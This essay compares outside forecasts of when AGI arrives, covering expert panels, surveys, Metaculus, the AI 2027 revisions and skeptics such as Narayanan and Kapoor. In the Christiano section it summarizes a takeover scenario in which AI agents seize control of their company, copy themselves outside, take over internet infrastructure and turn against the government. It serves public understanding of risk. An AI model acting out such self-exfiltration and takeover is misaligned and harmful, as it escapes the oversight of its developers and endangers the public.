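People outside the labs have less to gain from predicting an early date for AGI, but they disagree about the timing even more than lab leaders do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In spring 2026, the median expert on a standing forecasting panel expected AGI in 2050.

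That gap comes partly from different definitions and partly from what happened in the six months between the two forecasts. But the forecasters also disagree about whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

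This is a high bar. A system that beat top professionals in every office job except one wouldn't qualify, though it would easily meet OpenAI's charter definition, which requires only that a system outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the same answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when it would arrive. Such indirect questions are easy to misreport, and the institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel's first results, after readers found that it had misdescribed one.

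The panel's short-range forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. METR's November results imply that the horizon is already about seven hours, if GPT-5's success curve still applies. At the recent pace, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

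The forecast made in the spring would then be off by more than three years. The panel's 2050 date for AGI isn't necessarily as far off, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the panel's AGI has to succeed in every office occupation. An expert who thinks running a hospital department is the hard part of reaching AGI could be badly wrong about coding and still have little reason to change the date.

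### How the wording moves the date

In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, are too old to show what researchers expect now, but they are still the best demonstration of how much the answer depends on the question. Forecasters on Metaculus answer a different question, which is when the first general AI system will be announced. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the Metaculus page from February 2026.

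| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Somebody announces a single system that meets Metaculus's tests | August 2032 |
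| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The last two rows can't both be right. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could do rather than whether employers would use them.

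The most likely explanation is that the questions made people picture different things. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Imagining a surgeon at work may bring more obstacles to mind than being asked about "every task".

The researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but they also gave a 10% chance of it happening by 2027. People who cite 2047 as proof that experts ruled out AGI soon tend to leave out that 10% chance. The median was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, when it was 2060.

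Metaculus has the opposite problem, because its criteria are precise but narrow. One of them requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A system that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car. A system could also pass all the tests and still be unable to run an office for a month. The August 2032 forecast is for when a system will pass those tests, and it was made before most of the year's surprises.

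In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics often quote this figure, but it doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, since someone could doubt that scaling would work and still expect a new method next year. It is also unclear whether respondents would count the reinforcement learning behind today's models as a "current approach".

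### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI that automates coding could lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. According to a note added that November, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, and their median estimates were later. For example, someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2028.

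The difference confused The Guardian and other newspapers, which reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. They had compared the old most likely year with a date from the group's new model, whose default settings reflected Eli Lifland's assumptions rather than Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects the mistake and lists both men's medians over the years. In these forecasts, AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is a much higher standard than most definitions but lower than superintelligence.

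| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 after work on the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors found in the group's model; evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
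| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; the strength of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Three ways of predicting automated coding gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | Before 2028: 35 to 65%, depending on the author | Before 2028: 35 to 65%, depending on the author | METR's report on Anthropic |

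The April dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. The rows aren't fully comparable, because in its August update the project began basing all its dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Only some of its forecasters had assumed this before, so a little of the apparent shortening may come from the change in assumption.

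Kokotajlo moved his median later by about two and a half years and then reversed most of that change, all within 20 months. This counts in the group's favor, since people who bend evidence to fit a belief rarely move their dates away from it. But any one of these dates was a poor guide to what he would think a year later.

The group also grades its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%, and the August update gave 70 to 90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-center construction, while the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. That speed-up was supposed to drive everything else in the scenario. A reply on the same page pointed out that the leading lab's revenue had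 since passed the prediction.

### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic changed that last measure. It estimated how much the company had sped up and how much of that was due to AI, which together imply that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project calculates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

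Their main model simulates many futures with different assumptions about how fast AI takes over research. For the new forecast, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs is February 2027. When they also required the factor to have been 1.2 in May, the median moved later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, including one that assumes no further acceleration.

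The weakness is in the filtering. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the few runs that matched is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But if the model is wrong, those runs may have matched November for the wrong reasons and may be no guide to 2027. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

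The simpler methods only partly support the forecast, because several rely on figures from Anthropic, such as its staff's estimates of their own productivity. METR's report also depends on Anthropic's data, so much of the evidence comes from one lab.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) endorses METR's findings on AI speeding up AI research but raises a different objection. Most people who expect AGI late don't deny that such a speedup could happen, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, since that could require data from fields where it is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that step, so someone who doubted it in October has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

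This is the best argument against the November forecast, but it doesn't rule out a very strange 2027. An AI that outperformed every human AI researcher would be enormously important even if it were mediocre at law.

Other forecasts fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people are beginning to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thinks they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, without needing METR to confirm what the labs were saying. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down.

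### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In November he warned an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

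In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. He put the chance of a takeover at 10%. If a takeover would require such a system, these estimates imply a roughly 30% chance that the system would lead to one. This inference is rough because the 10% may allow for some slowdown.

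*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that runs it, copies itself outside the company, takes over the infrastructure of the internet and then turns against the government. Christiano thinks no current method gives better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their research from being stolen.

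Each step is possible, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a small version of the first. But the one-in-three figure is a judgment, and people outside the labs can't check most of what it depends on. Christiano is also not quite an outsider, since he used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. His forecast is still more useful than most of what lab leaders say, because it has a deadline and a probability. It also means he thinks superintelligence within a year is unlikely, which Patel's headline, "We could be 12 months away", makes easy to miss.

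### The case for slower change

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for slow change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They treat inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products as separate stages. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and change working habits suited to steam power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or customers want proof that it is safe.

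The argument is strong for hospitals but weak for AI labs, which adopt their own tools within days and have no old factory to redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would so easily bring power over the world, so their case doesn't rest entirely on adoption.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers three predictions: AI will automate AI research, the result will be superintelligence, and the world will change soon afterward. He largely agrees with their direction but doubts their speed and scale, partly because extraordinary events are rare and a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence.

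That is a sensible starting point, but Williams acknowledges that it has a poor recent record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Williams finds none of the skeptical arguments decisive, including those he favors, and concludes that governments have to plan for the chance that the enthusiasts are right.

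Marcus and LeCun disagree with the labs about more than timing. Marcus co-wrote the reply in *Nature* that called the rumors of AGI exaggerated. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong foundation, and left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds systems meant to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. François Chollet has moved closer to the labs' view. In 2025, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, he said his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

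### How independent are the outsiders?

Many of the outsiders know one another, and some have worked for the labs or taken their money. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks. Jurkovic helped develop the argument that led Kokotajlo to move his median from 2027 to 2028. In August, Kokotajlo chose one of the main numbers in his forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

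The labs' opinions also influence the forecasts. In April the AI Futures Project listed, as one reason for its earlier dates, that lab researchers it respects kept saying automated AI research was coming soon. It gave their opinions little weight, though it was right to give them some. But citing the AI Futures Project as independent support for the labs counts the same belief twice. The November revisions have a similar problem because many of them followed from a single METR report.

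None of this biases forecasts in only one direction. Greenblatt belongs to the same circle, but in his late 2025 post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true. Skeptics have interests too. LeCun's company is worth more if language models disappoint, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*.

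### Where they differ from the labs

Almost all forecasters and researchers outside the labs accept that AI is improving quickly and already does a good deal of the work of AI research. Those with the shortest timelines now predict earlier dates than the labs do. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect one that beats the best human teams in 2027. Lifland (2026) responded to Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The main disagreements he listed were about whether to pause and whether an American slowdown would be enough without an international agreement, not about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

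The expert panel's 2050 forecast is closer to the labs' talk of "the AGI era" than it seems, because much of the gap comes from a definition that requires AI to do every office occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the labs mainly about AI's effects. The disagreement about capabilities is narrower, and is about whether success at AI research would carry over to everything else within a year or two.

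Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at Epoch AI, debated the question in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they agreed more than he had expected. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, but he thinks AI surpassing experts before 2029 is likely enough that the world needs a plan for it.

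Their predictions for 2027 differ enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online computer game store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
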